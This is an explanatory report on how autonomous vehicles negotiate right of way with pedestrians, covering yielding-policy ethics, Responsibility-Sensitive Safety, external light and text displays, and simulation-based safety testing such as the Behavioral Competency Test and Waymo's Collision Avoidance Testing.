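The 3 s estimate applies only where a collision would be almost harmless. At 0.2 m/s, a vehicle has about 1/5,000 of the kinetic energy it would have at 50 km/h, and it can stop within a few centimetres. The participants also knew that a person was ready to cut the power. Three of them forced emergency stops, and all three later said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. Soni and Fox expected a value more like millions of seconds in real traffic, and they suggest that the 3 s may partly measure the discomfort of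 having a vehicle come very close. The experiment supports the shape of the model's yielding curve at very low speed, but it gives no value of C that a developer could use on a street.

### The ethics and law of a deliberate threat

If the vehicle can penalise pedestrians only by hitting them, the Sequential Chicken model requires it to hit somebody occasionally. Camara and Fox call this undesirable and unethical. They also point out that the law may treat a death caused by a deliberate programming choice as premeditated, and so closer to murder than to an accident.

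They propose replacing the rare collision with a small penalty that the vehicle can impose more often, such as coming uncomfortably close. People usually keep strangers out of a personal zone extending about 1.2 m from the body, so a slow vehicle could make someone uneasy without touching them. This option seems much easier to defend, and it doesn't depend on the pedestrian believing that the vehicle would hit them. However, it would bother anxious or disabled people more than confident people, who are more likely to exploit the vehicle.

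Camara and Fox also calculate the distances at which the vehicle's choice decides the outcome. A car at 50 km/h that needs half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s² cannot stop in time for someone who steps out less than 19 m ahead. Someone who steps out more than 35 m ahead can cross the lane before the car arrives. Between those distances, the pedestrian depends on the car to brake, so any refusal to yield that puts someone at risk happens there. Beyond 35 m, the vehicle can hold its speed to signal that it intends to go first, and the pedestrian can still respond safely.

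A UK consultation asked whether an autonomous vehicle could ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that one who did not move might be injured. In the responses, published by the Scottish Law Commission, about 60 of the 125 people and organisations who addressed the question were strongly against and about 30 gave arguments in favour, most with conditions. Opponents worried especially about people who are blind, deaf or unable to move quickly. The charity Deafblind UK would accept edging only if the sensors could stop the vehicle before any contact.

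Charles Fox, who co-developed Sequential Chicken, most strongly supported giving vehicles a credible threat. Fox argued that a vehicle without one would make no progress at all, though it would extremely rarely have to carry the threat out. The minibus trials don't support such an absolute claim, since the great majority of people did not exploit vehicles that always stopped.

Other respondents gave separate answers for cases that the question had combined. Apollo Vehicle Safety distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately allowing contact, which it thought unlikely ever to be acceptable. The Freight Transport Association would allow edging when pedestrians were moving but not when they were standing still. Under both positions, a vehicle could creep towards moving pedestrians but would stop before reaching anyone who stood still.

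Some respondents wanted to make it an offence to obstruct an autonomous vehicle. Michieli and Badia tested a fine of 15 points for cyclists who cross in front of one, and in their revised game the cyclist always gives way. But they also raised the cyclist's payoff for waiting while the vehicle stops from 3 points to 15. With the fine alone, riding across would still be worth 5 points and waiting 3, so the cyclist would keep riding. The cycling and walking charity Sustrans argued strongly against any law that stops people crossing where they wish.

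### Safety limits on any policy

Whichever policy a developer picks, separate software can check each planned movement against fixed limits and override it. The best-known set of limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. It turns five rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit the car in front.
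- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way if another driver takes it.
- Take care where you cannot see.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

For following another car, the minimum distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, during which its acceleration may be as high as a. It then brakes at b₁ or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than b₂. The formula covers the worst case under these assumptions.

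The minimum distance depends heavily on how hard each car is assumed to brake. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, ρ is 0.5 s and a is 2 m/s², the minimum is 58 m, or 2.3 s, when the car in front might brake at 8 m/s² and the car behind is guaranteed to brake at only 4 m/s². It falls to 17 m, or 0.7 s, when both brake at 6 m/s². Both settings would forbid some merges that real drivers make, with as little as 10 m to the car behind. Strict values can therefore bring back the freezing problem at a busy ramp, but loosening them protects people only as long as nobody brakes harder than the developer assumed.

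The rule on right of way addresses the roundabout crashes in the Autoware tests by requiring the vehicle to brake for the aggressive driver, even though that driver is in the wrong. The last rule forbids deliberately threatening a collision, since a vehicle that fails to brake for 2% of pedestrians causes crashes that it could avoid. A vehicle can still be assertive within these limits, for example by creeping forward or by holding its speed while it has room to stop.

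### What operators and developers say about assertiveness

In late 2025 Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic.

In the UK consultation, the British developer Wayve expected that vehicles would probably have to edge through pedestrians in most city centres because of how people already behave, and it called for public engagement and rigorous testing. FiveAI, another British developer, took a similar position, arguing that a vehicle might well edge through a crowd safely at low speed. It also thought that pedestrians who fail to move should expect some possibility of injury, as they would with a human driver.

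Companies also have a commercial reason to choose a driving style. Fox told the consultation that, in informal conversations, a car maker whose brand is associated with assertiveness had shown interest in programming its vehicles to match. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, warned that manufacturers might compete by having their vehicles cut in more aggressively to save passengers time. People outside the vehicle would bear most of the added risk.

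## Showing the vehicle's intention by motion and by external displays

People near an autonomous vehicle have to work out whether it will yield. In an ordinary car they can look at the driver, but in an autonomous vehicle the driver's seat may be empty or hold a passenger looking at a phone. Designers can make the vehicle's movement easier to read, add an external display (a light, sign or sound that tells people outside what the vehicle is doing), or do both.

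*Lost in Transmission*, published in 2024 by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, recommends that autonomous vehicles communicate mainly by changing speed and position as a human driver would, since most interactions on city streets are silent. It advises manufacturers to use explicit signals only where movement no longer settles who goes first.

### Making the motion readable

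A yielding car's time to arrival falls before it rises, so the car looks more dangerous before it looks safe. How far this time falls depends on where the car stops. Suppose the car brakes at a constant rate a and stops s metres short of the conflict space. With y metres left before it stops, its speed is √(2ay) and the conflict space is y + s metres away. The time to arrival is lowest when y = s, where it equals √(2s/a).

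The table applies this to a car that brakes from 50 km/h at 2 m/s².

| Stops short of the conflict space by | Starts braking at | Lowest time to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 49 m | 1.0 s |
| 2.5 m | 51 m | 1.6 s |
| 6.3 m | 54 m | 2.5 s |
| 12.3 m | 60 m | 3.5 s |

An ordinary adult needs 2.5 s to cross the lane. If the car brakes to stop 6.3 m short of the pedestrian's path, that person could step out at any point during the braking and still get across, even if the car then released the brake and continued at its current speed. For someone who walks at 1.0 m/s, the car would have to stop 12.3 m short. Stopping at 6.3 m instead of 1 m delays the passengers by about 0.4 s.

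Two virtual-reality experiments described earlier fit this reasoning, though neither tested the formula. In one, many people waited until a car that stopped 2.5 m short had almost halted. In the other, people felt safe to cross sooner when the car stopped further away. Stopping further away presumably helps only up to a point, because people may think a car that stops 12 m back is dropping off a passenger, and drivers behind may try to pass it.

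Braking early and lightly suits pedestrians best, but the software sometimes detects somebody late. The car can then brake harder at the start than at the end. With 50 m left before the stopping point, even braking slows the car by about 10 km/h in the first 1.5 s. Braking at 3 m/s² for those 1.5 s slows it by 16 km/h, and the car can then ease to 1.4 m/s². It takes 8.4 s to stop instead of 7.2 s and passengers feel firmer braking at first, but the pedestrian sees a clear change in speed sooner.

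Slowing is still ambiguous because a vehicle may slow to yield, out of caution or because it is uncertain (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026, *eHMI for All*). If a vehicle slows for every object it is uncertain about, its braking becomes a weaker sign that it will yield.

Pulling away needs the same care, because a stationary car gives no clue about what it will do next. A car that starts 2 m from the conflict space and accelerates at 2 m/s² reaches it in 1.4 s, too soon for somebody who steps out just as the car starts. A car that starts 6.3 m away and accelerates at 1 m/s² takes 3.5 s.

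### Stops and hesitations on video

Videos of self-driving cars show what happens when their motion is hard to read. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen examined 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos and found what they called "the halting problem", according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). In The Conversation's *Driverless cars*, Brown says the cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as the software detects a problem, which can create a bigger one.

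*Walking with Robots* (2026) summarises cases in which a self-driving car seems to be waiting for another car but starts to move just as the other does. Both then stop, and for a moment nobody can tell who will go.

A fixed waiting time would make this worse, since two vehicles with the same software that stopped at the same time would also start at the same time. Random waiting times help only if they vary enough. Suppose each of two drivers starts at a random moment within the next second and needs half a second to notice that the other has moved. Both will start in 75% of cases. If they spread their starts over three seconds, both will start in 31% of cases.

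Wavering may also come from how a planner revises its decision. If the vehicle goes whenever the estimated chance that the other driver will yield is above 50%, and that estimate drifts between 45% and 55%, the vehicle will start and stop repeatedly. A designer can instead set two thresholds, so that the vehicle goes only above 70%, for example, and returns to waiting only below 30%. It must still brake if somebody moves into its path.

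The videos are useful for finding faults, but they don't show how often any of this happens, because people choose which clips to upload and odd behaviour attracts viewers. The footage is also from 2023 or earlier, and the software has changed since. Scarì and colleagues add that case-by-case studies of this kind lack fine detail about how an interaction unfolds and how the people involved perceive it.

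Autonomous vehicles need to do more than make their stops easy to read, because human drivers also make and accept offers through movement, as Brown (2024) notes in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*. Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen (2022) documented this kind of coordination in *Designing Motion*, using video from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States. Brown says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that computers still struggle with this coordination.

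### What a display can show

*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on external displays from 2014 to 2025. Lights were the most common design, with 163 studies, followed by screens with 153. Other studies tested animated eyes, projections on the road, sounds and devices that pedestrians carry. Across these designs, most messages to pedestrians are of four types.

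| Message | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | A turquoise lamp shows that software is driving | Whether the vehicle has seen anybody or will stop |
| Detection | A light follows the pedestrian | Whether the vehicle will yield to the person it has detected |
| Intention | "I am stopping" | Whether other vehicles will stop |
| Advice | "Walk" | Whom it addresses, and whether the rest of the road is clear |

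Advice is the most disputed kind of message because it covers things the vehicle doesn't control. A car can detect that it is braking, but "Walk" also implies that no cyclist is passing and that the next lane is safe. The message may also reach people it wasn't meant for, such as a child further down the street. The International Transport Forum therefore prefers "I yield" to "You can cross". Tran and colleagues report that earlier reviews mostly agree, but pedestrians in experiments sometimes prefer direct instructions.

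The displays companies put on the road are simpler than those researchers test. In 2020 Waymo added a roof dome that showed riders which car was theirs. By 2023 the dome also showed symbols warning that a pedestrian was crossing in front of the car, and messages telling cyclists that a door was about to open. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lamps that show when automated driving is on. Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai, two Chinese operators, rely mainly on the vehicle's motion to show its intention.

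### A light band for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Most experiments involve one pedestrian and one vehicle. Colley and colleagues had 40 people take the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist in turn on a virtual street. The autonomous vehicle always stopped for them. In half the trials, a cyan band around all four sides of the vehicle pulsed slowly when it intended to yield. Nobody told the participants what the band meant.

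| | Without the band | With the band |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, from −3 to +3 | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 20 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Driver's time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclist's time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

Drivers, pedestrians and cyclists all felt better with the band, but only drivers moved off sooner. Pedestrians took about as long with it as without it, and cyclists took longer. Cyclists also looked at the vehicles more in most conditions when the band was on, which may be why they were slower.

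The drivers wanted to turn left at a German junction without signs, where the priority rules left three cars in deadlock, each having to wait for another. The autonomous vehicle's movement helped little, since a waiting car looks the same whatever it is about to do. The band probably saved the drivers time because it supplied information that the motion didn't. The pedestrians had another cue because they saw a car brake to a stop for them.

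The band was never wrong in this experiment and the vehicle always yielded, so the higher trust scores don't show whether people would trust it too much when it failed. All the participants were between 21 and 30 years old.

### Two lanes and conflicting messages

*Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when several vehicles have displays. In virtual reality, 45 people aged 20 to 28 crossed two lanes of autonomous vehicles driving at 14.4 km/h, 4 s apart. Only the cars in one lane yielded. Some cars showed no message, some described what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving") and some gave advice ("Walk" or "Stop").

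Without displays, participants waited 11.7 s on average before crossing. When only the cars in the near lane had displays, participants waited 8.9 s if the displays gave descriptions and 7.6 s if they gave advice. When cars in both lanes had displays, participants waited 13.4 to 15.0 s, longer than with no displays. Testing displays only in the near lane would have suggested that they speed up crossing.

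Margins were also smaller with displays. The average post-encroachment time in the near lane was 2.6 s without displays, 1.7 to 2.0 s when vehicles in one lane had them, and 1.2 to 1.9 s when vehicles in both lanes did. People setting off sooner could explain some of the reduction with displays in one lane, but not the smaller margins when people waited longer.

The researchers also estimated how many people a yielding car's display misled about the non-yielding cars. They counted participants as misled if the time they spent looking at the non-yielding cars and the time they spent waiting for them both fell below thresholds taken from trials in which the yielding cars had no display. The table shows the share of the 45 participants counted as misled.

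| Which cars yielded | What the non-yielding cars showed | Yielding cars showed "Walk" | Yielding cars showed "Braking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far lane | Nothing | 53.3% | 11.1% |
| Far lane | "Driving" | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| Far lane | "Stop" | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| Near lane | Nothing | 42.2% | 15.6% |
| Near lane | "Driving" | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Near lane | "Stop" | 4.4% | 31.1% |

The first row is the best evidence against displays that tell pedestrians what to do. When a car in the far lane displayed "Walk", which was accurate for that car, 24 of the 45 people paid too little attention to the near lane, where the cars were not stopping. When it displayed "Braking", only 5 did. Adding "Stop" to the near cars hardly helped, perhaps because people then had two instructions and no way to choose between them, but adding "Driving" did help.

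But in the last two rows, "Braking" misled far more people than "Walk". This result is hard to explain, and it means that descriptions are not safer in every arrangement. Participants also rated advice as more useful and more satisfying.

The study used participants' looking and waiting to measure whether they were misled, so it counted people who took too little care, not people a car would have hit. The researchers had also told participants to pay attention to information on the vehicles, which may have given the displays more influence than they would have on a street.

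### Hidden drivers

Field researchers can study how people react to a seemingly driverless car without using a real autonomous vehicle. They hide the driver in a costume shaped like a car seat, sometimes called a "ghost driver" set-up, and drive among people who don't know about the disguise. According to Tran and colleagues, early trials of this kind found that the cues people read from a vehicle's motion largely still apply when nobody is visible at the wheel.

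Virtual-reality studies tend to find clear advantages for external displays, while physical prototypes and hidden-driver studies give more mixed and sometimes inconclusive results. One likely reason is that a participant in a headset has little to look at besides the vehicle and knows that the study is about it, whereas somebody crossing a real street may never notice the display. The measures also differ, since laboratory studies often record reaction times and errors, while studies with physical prototypes in traffic often rely on people's ratings.

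Hidden-driver studies are limited because the car moves like a human-driven car. Scarì and colleagues point out that participants never see how actual driving software behaves. People who calmly cross in front of a hidden human driver may still hesitate in front of a car whose software stops it for no visible reason.

### Over-trust, wrong messages and people who cannot see them

The more reliable a display is, the less reason people have to check it. Suppose a fleet shows its yielding light 100,000 times a day and the light is wrong once in 10,000 times. Ten times a day, the light indicates that a car will stop when it won't. Someone who also watches the car's speed can still wait, but a person who has seen hundreds of correct lights may no longer watch the speed. Ye and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which overly directive messages prompted people to cross too soon, even when it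 was unsafe. Only 14 of the studies that Tran and colleagues classified cover malfunctions, misleading signals and over-trust, compared with 89 on what the message should be.

A designer can make a yielding light less likely to be wrong by connecting it to the brakes instead of to the planner's forecast, so that it comes on only after the vehicle has committed to stopping and has begun to slow. The light then comes on a little later. People who learn that a light means "yielding" may also wait for one from vehicles that don't have it.

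Lights and text don't help people who can't see them. Colley and colleagues cite a study in which visually impaired people preferred clear speech to other kinds of message. But speech is hard to hear in traffic, and with four vehicles at a junction, a listener may not know which one is stopping. Vibrating devices avoid the noise problem but require every pedestrian to carry one. Waymo's cars can play a high-pitched melody for people with low vision, but it is meant to help riders find their car, not to help pedestrians cross.

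Tran and colleagues compare this with the history of audible signals at pedestrian crossings. Even the main organisations of blind people in the United States disagreed about whether the signals were necessary, partly because badly made ones could add to the danger. Over time the debate shifted to where to install them, for whom, and in what form.

### Are displays needed at all?

The best argument against external displays is that motion already settles nearly every encounter. The roadside counts described earlier show that drivers on ordinary city streets rarely wave or flash their lights, so people lose few signals they use when a vehicle has no driver. A 2022 review by de Winter and Dodou, summarised by Tran and colleagues, also lists the objections that displays compete for pedestrians' limited attention, encourage over-reliance, and come in so many designs that there is no good way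 to choose between them.

Supporters of external displays reply that a vehicle need not be limited to what human drivers do. They argue that a display can correct misreadings of motion, replace eye contact and show that software is driving, and that people say they want one. The argument about eye contact is weak at speed, because pedestrians usually can't see a driver's eyes until late in the vehicle's approach. It is stronger in a car park or at a deadlock, where vehicles are slow and people do look at each other.

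Both sides could accept the narrower claim that displays help when a vehicle's motion reveals little about its intention. The claim fits the results for Colley's drivers at the deadlock and for the pedestrians who gained no time from a display when a car was visibly braking for them. However, this interpretation rests on one experiment, and the tasks differed in other ways. Ye's results suggest that a display that helps on one car may do harm when every car has one. Vehicles whose movement people can already read probably don't need a yielding signal for an ordinary crossing.

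### Rules on lamps and displays

Few rules mention communication with pedestrians. The table shows the rules as of 2025, according to Tran and colleagues. The UN and American rules restrict vehicle lights in general, while China and Singapore wrote theirs for automated vehicles.

| Place | Rule or standard | Effect on a display |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulations | Regulation No. 149 | Projections onto the road may use only white symbols |
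| United States | Federal safety standard FMVSS 108 | Limits the colour, position, brightness and flashing of exterior lamps |
| China | Draft national standard from 2023, not yet final | Specifies lamps that show automated driving is on |
| Singapore | Road traffic rules as amended in 2024 | Automated vehicles on trial must show distinctive lighting in automated mode |

The European Union uses the UN lighting regulations when it approves new vehicles, so the same limit would apply there to a coloured zebra crossing projected in front of a car, an idea popular with concept designers. UN working groups have been discussing lamps for automated vehicles since 2019. In the United States, SAE International's recommended practice J3134 covers the design of a lamp that marks automated driving, but it doesn't override the federal limits. The colours and symbols of American road signs also matter,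 since a display that looks like a traffic signal could confuse drivers.

The rules written specifically for automated vehicles deal mainly with showing whether the vehicle is driving itself, which is the least disputed message. A lamp that shows software is driving helps pedestrians decide whether to step out only if they already know how such vehicles behave. Tran and colleagues propose that regulators standardise a few features, such as colours, brightness and when a lamp comes on, and leave room for extra signals in places such as shared streets. They compare this with turn indicators, whose colour and blink rate are regulated but whose shape is up to the manufacturer.

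### A procedure for the designer

1. Set the stopping distance from the slowest pedestrian the vehicle should serve. If that person needs T seconds to cross the lane and the car brakes at a, it should stop at least aT²/2 short of the conflict space. Where there isn't room, brake harder at the start.

2. Once the vehicle has yielded, keep it still until the person has cleared its path or has plainly declined to go. Then pull away slowly enough for somebody who changes their mind.

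3. Test the vehicle with no display and record where people hesitate or set off at the same time as the vehicle. If the trouble is an unexplained stop, correct the motion, because a light would only decorate it.

4. Add a display where hesitation remains and the vehicle is slow or stationary. Show what the vehicle itself is doing, link the signal to the brakes and avoid advice. Provide a sound as well if blind people are likely to depend on the signal, and check that they can tell which vehicle it comes from.

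5. Test the display with two lanes, several pedestrians and vehicles without displays, and include trials in which it is wrong. Drop it if more people step in front of vehicles that are not yielding, even if the participants like it.

6. Check the lamp rules in every country where the vehicle will drive before settling on a colour or a projection.

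## Testing the vehicle against modelled people before release

Once a developer has decided when the vehicle yields and how it shows its intention, the developer still has to find out whether the vehicle is safe around people, without experimenting on them. Supervised driving on real roads helps, but crashes are rare. Drivers in Michigan had about three per million miles between 2016 and 2021, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle crashes no more often, a developer would need a million miles without a single crash, and every big change to the software would restart the count. Much of the testing therefore happens in simulation, where the other road users are models.

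### Why a recording cannot test an interaction

The simplest simulation replays recorded traffic but replaces one of the cars with one driven by the new software. Everyone else moves exactly as they did in the recording, so the test works only while the software drives much as the original driver did.

Suppose a recording shows a driver passing a pedestrian who waits at the kerb, at 50 km/h and with another car 15 m behind. In the replay, the new software drives the front car and brakes at 2 m/s² to let the pedestrian cross. The car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the front car 3.9 s later, although a real driver would have slowed down. The pedestrian stays at the kerb however long the front car waits, because the recorded one did. The replay has produced a false crash, and the developer still doesn't know whether the pedestrian would have understood the braking.

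Replays can also make bad driving look good, because a driver who made room for the recorded car makes the same room for the software, however clumsily it merges.

Developers can instead script the other road users, for example to turn across the vehicle's path at a set moment, but a scripted driver does not respond either. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which driving software avoids a scripted car. When autonomous vehicles take both roles, with the same starting points and destinations, they collide because each reacts to the other. The paper's search method, EVITA, looks for such cases by checking when a vehicle changes its planned path and whether another road user or a traffic signal is the likely cause. That is close to the definition of interactive behaviour used for people, but EVITA's road users are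 all autonomous vehicles.

A reactive agent is a simulated road user that responds to the vehicle under test, in the kind of closed loop described earlier. In *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) packaged one driver model to run in three simulators, and it behaved consistently in all of them. An outside assessor could use such a package to test a vehicle against the same simulated people its developer used, though those people may still behave differently from real ones.

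### How an error in the modelled person becomes an error in the safety estimate

Suppose the vehicle pulls out in front of a car that is 25 m away and travelling at 50 km/h. The simulated driver reacts after 0.5 s, brakes at 8 m/s² and stops within 19 m. If real drivers take 1 s to react, they need 26 m to stop, so they hit the vehicle at about 14 km/h. Every simulated run ends safely, so a developer who tunes the vehicle in this simulator will let it keep pulling out at that distance.

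A model can also be wrong about how often people do something dangerous. The estimated crash rate is the probability of the behaviour multiplied by the probability that the vehicle crashes when it happens. If one simulated pedestrian in 10,000 steps out late, and the vehicle hits one in ten of those, the estimate is one collision per 100,000 encounters. If one real pedestrian in 2,500 steps out late, the true rate is four times the estimate. Running more simulations with the same model makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

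The most worrying errors concern behaviour that the vehicle itself provokes. If drivers cut in more closely in front of autonomous vehicles, as the field experiment described earlier suggests, a model fitted to traffic between human drivers will understate how often close cut-ins happen. The realism scores for simulated agents would not show this error either, because they compare the agents with recordings of the same kind of traffic.

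### The Behavioral Competency Test and the Driving Intelligence Test

In October 2026, Henry Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, published a framework for independent assessors who cannot inspect a vehicle's software. Part I of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes its two tests.

The **Behavioral Competency Test** resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or to a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk. For cut-ins, the researchers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and graded each combination of distance and speed by how hard the vehicle would have to brake. A case is high-risk if fewer than 1% of the human drivers braked that hard. The test leaves out cases that are trivial or beyond anything the drivers managed, and samples the high-risk ones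 most densely. The vehicle faces each case three times. It fails a skill if it collides even once, and it fails the whole test if it fails any skill.

Liu and colleagues chose the number of cases to reach 95% confidence that the vehicle has the skill. But they assume that a vehicle that passes one case also passes similar cases, so the 95% describes how thoroughly the cases cover the possibilities. An unpredictable vehicle might pass one case and fail a similar one.

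In the cut-in test, the other driver keeps a constant speed and does not react to the vehicle once the manoeuvre starts. This makes the test repeatable on a real track, but it measures only how the vehicle responds and does not test negotiation.

The **Driving Intelligence Test** puts the vehicle into simulated traffic for whole trips, and the other drivers react. Liu and colleagues gave each of these drivers a small probability of temporarily overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours. They then scaled the probabilities of the different errors until the mix of crashes resembled real crash statistics.

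The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers. The rates are close partly because the scaling was designed to match crash statistics. The method assumes that crashes rise in proportion to each kind of error. The researchers accept that this holds only for small changes, so they repeat the adjustment in rounds.

### Importance sampling

Dangerous behaviour is rare even among fallible simulated drivers, so the Driving Intelligence Test makes it more common and then corrects for the difference.

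Suppose a driver pulls out without looking in one encounter in a million, a probability of 10⁻⁶. To see how the vehicle copes with 100 such drivers, an assessor would have to simulate 100 million encounters. If the simulator raises the probability to 10⁻², 10,000 encounters are enough. Each occurrence is now 10,000 times too common, so it counts with a weight of

10⁻⁶ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴

If the vehicle crashes in 20 of the 100, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 10⁻⁴ / 10,000, or one crash in five million encounters. Running the full 100 million encounters would give the same estimate on average.

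A simulated driver makes many choices over a trip, and the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the simulator makes one choice 100 times more likely and a later one 10 times more likely, a crash on that trip counts as a thousandth of a crash.

The method's estimate is right on average, but it can become unstable if the vehicle fails in situations that the simulator has not made more common. In the example, an encounter in which the driver behaves normally has a weight of about 1.01. One crash in such an encounter would count as much as 10,000 crashes in the encounters that the simulator made more common, and would raise the estimate about 500-fold.

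At each moment, the Driving Intelligence Test picks the road user whose possible actions are most dangerous and makes those actions more likely, while everyone else behaves normally. It estimates the danger from how likely a human driver would be to crash, because the assessor has no model of the vehicle. That could matter for a vehicle that makes mistakes a human wouldn't.

Liu and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, but it is unbiased only relative to their simulated traffic. If real drivers pull out four times as often as the simulated ones, the weight should be 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the estimated crash rate is a quarter of the true rate.

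### Results for an open-source Level 4 system

Part II of the study applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, the open-source driving system whose trouble at roundabouts was described earlier. Autoware.Universe passed on 6 of the 14 skills. The table shows the eight it failed and one it passed.

| Situation | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% |
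| An oncoming car enters the vehicle's lane | 71% |
| Another car turns left across its path | 56% |
| Another car enters the roundabout it is on | 46% |
| The vehicle turns right | 32% |
| The vehicle enters a roundabout | 7% |
| Another car turns right into its path | 3% |
| The vehicle turns left without a protected signal | 3% |
| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 0% |

The same software never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk but hit most of those who crossed elsewhere. In 71% of the crosswalk runs, it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path before moving, although in 4% it moved less than a second after. Liu and colleagues treat excessive caution as a fault too, partly because unexpected braking can cause a rear-end crash.

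In the Driving Intelligence Test, a vehicle running Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test facility with roundabouts and junctions. It had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The human figure is probably too low because crash records miss many minor collisions, but it is nowhere near 1,000 times too low. The simulation also gave Autoware the exact positions of everyone nearby, so the estimate leaves out any crashes that sensor errors would cause. Liu and colleagues don't expect Autoware to match commercial systems such as Waymo's, and the result doesn't show how safe those systems are.

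The trips also exposed a fault the researchers had not thought to look for. On a small roundabout, another car sometimes edged into the vehicle's path, and the vehicle planned a way around it and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in particular positions. The developers fixed the fault after hearing about it.

The tests were also run on a real track to check that they work outside a computer. For the Driving Intelligence Test, a Lincoln running Autoware drove on an otherwise empty track among virtual cars that its software treated as real. One of the virtual cars ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. For the Behavioral Competency Test, a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software faced a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. It passed all ten cases, but this is weak evidence, because a vehicle that fails one such case in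 four would pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

### Surprise as a measure of conflict

A harmless encounter can have a low post-encroachment time. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), all then at Waymo, propose that a conflict needs both closeness and surprise. A cyclist who deliberately cuts close behind a moving car surprises nobody, so the pass would not count as a conflict.

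They measure surprise with a neural network that predicts where each road user will go, with probabilities. One of their measures, which they call residual information, compares what happened with what was most likely:

surprise = ln(probability of the likeliest outcome / probability of what happened)

Suppose the network gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 90% chance of waiting and a 10% chance of stepping out. The surprise is 0 if they wait and ln 9, or 2.2, if they step out. If the chances are 99% and 1%, the surprise at stepping out is 4.6. If they are 50% each, the surprise is 0 either way. This is reasonable because a driver who thinks a pedestrian is as likely to go as to wait should already be prepared for both.

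Another measure, called antithesis, compares a prediction made a couple of seconds ago with the current prediction for the same future moment. It counts only shifts towards outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Hard braking changes the prediction before it changes the car's position much, so antithesis can detect a surprising action earlier.

The researchers demonstrated the measures on only two events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. The scores also depend on the network, so one trained where drivers rarely stop at zebra crossings would give ordinary yielding a high surprise score. Someone must also decide which surprises matter, because an unexpected stop on a parallel road doesn't affect the driver who sees it.

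### Reference drivers and Collision Avoidance Testing

A vehicle's crash count is hard to judge without a reference driver, a model of how a person would have done in the same situations. Waymo's first reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it arises.

Reaction time in traffic often has no obvious starting point. NIEON measures it from the start of the surprising event, and its modelled response time increases linearly with the time the surprise takes to build up. If a hypothetical driver's response time were 0.4 s plus 0.7 times the build-up time, the driver would respond after about 0.6 s to a pedestrian who lunges into the road within 0.3 s, and after 1.45 s to one who drifts out over 1.5 s. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about 12 m farther before the driver responded in the second case.

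Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering the constant, which is like choosing a quicker driver from the population. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) report in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that the company sets a stricter standard for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. NIEON also has an advantage over people because the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turned out best.

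Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing puts the vehicle's software and NIEON through the same emergencies, all started by another road user. Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it assembled over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Test staff act out many of the scenarios on a closed track, and Waymo then runs the software on the recorded sensor data in simulation. Some scenarios reflect what the company had learned about San Francisco, such as a person breaking out of a crowd or jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

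Kusano and colleagues sort the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the vehicle must do at least as well as NIEON in every group, on both collisions and serious injuries. An overall score could hide poor performance with cyclists if the vehicle did well with cars. Waymo also selects scenarios that separate better drivers from worse ones, because a scenario adds little if the reference driver always crashes or never does.

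The vehicle met the standard. Kusano and colleagues do not publish the margins for each group, so readers can't tell whether it passed easily or barely. Repeating about 70 scenarios on the track checks the simulator, which has to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests do.

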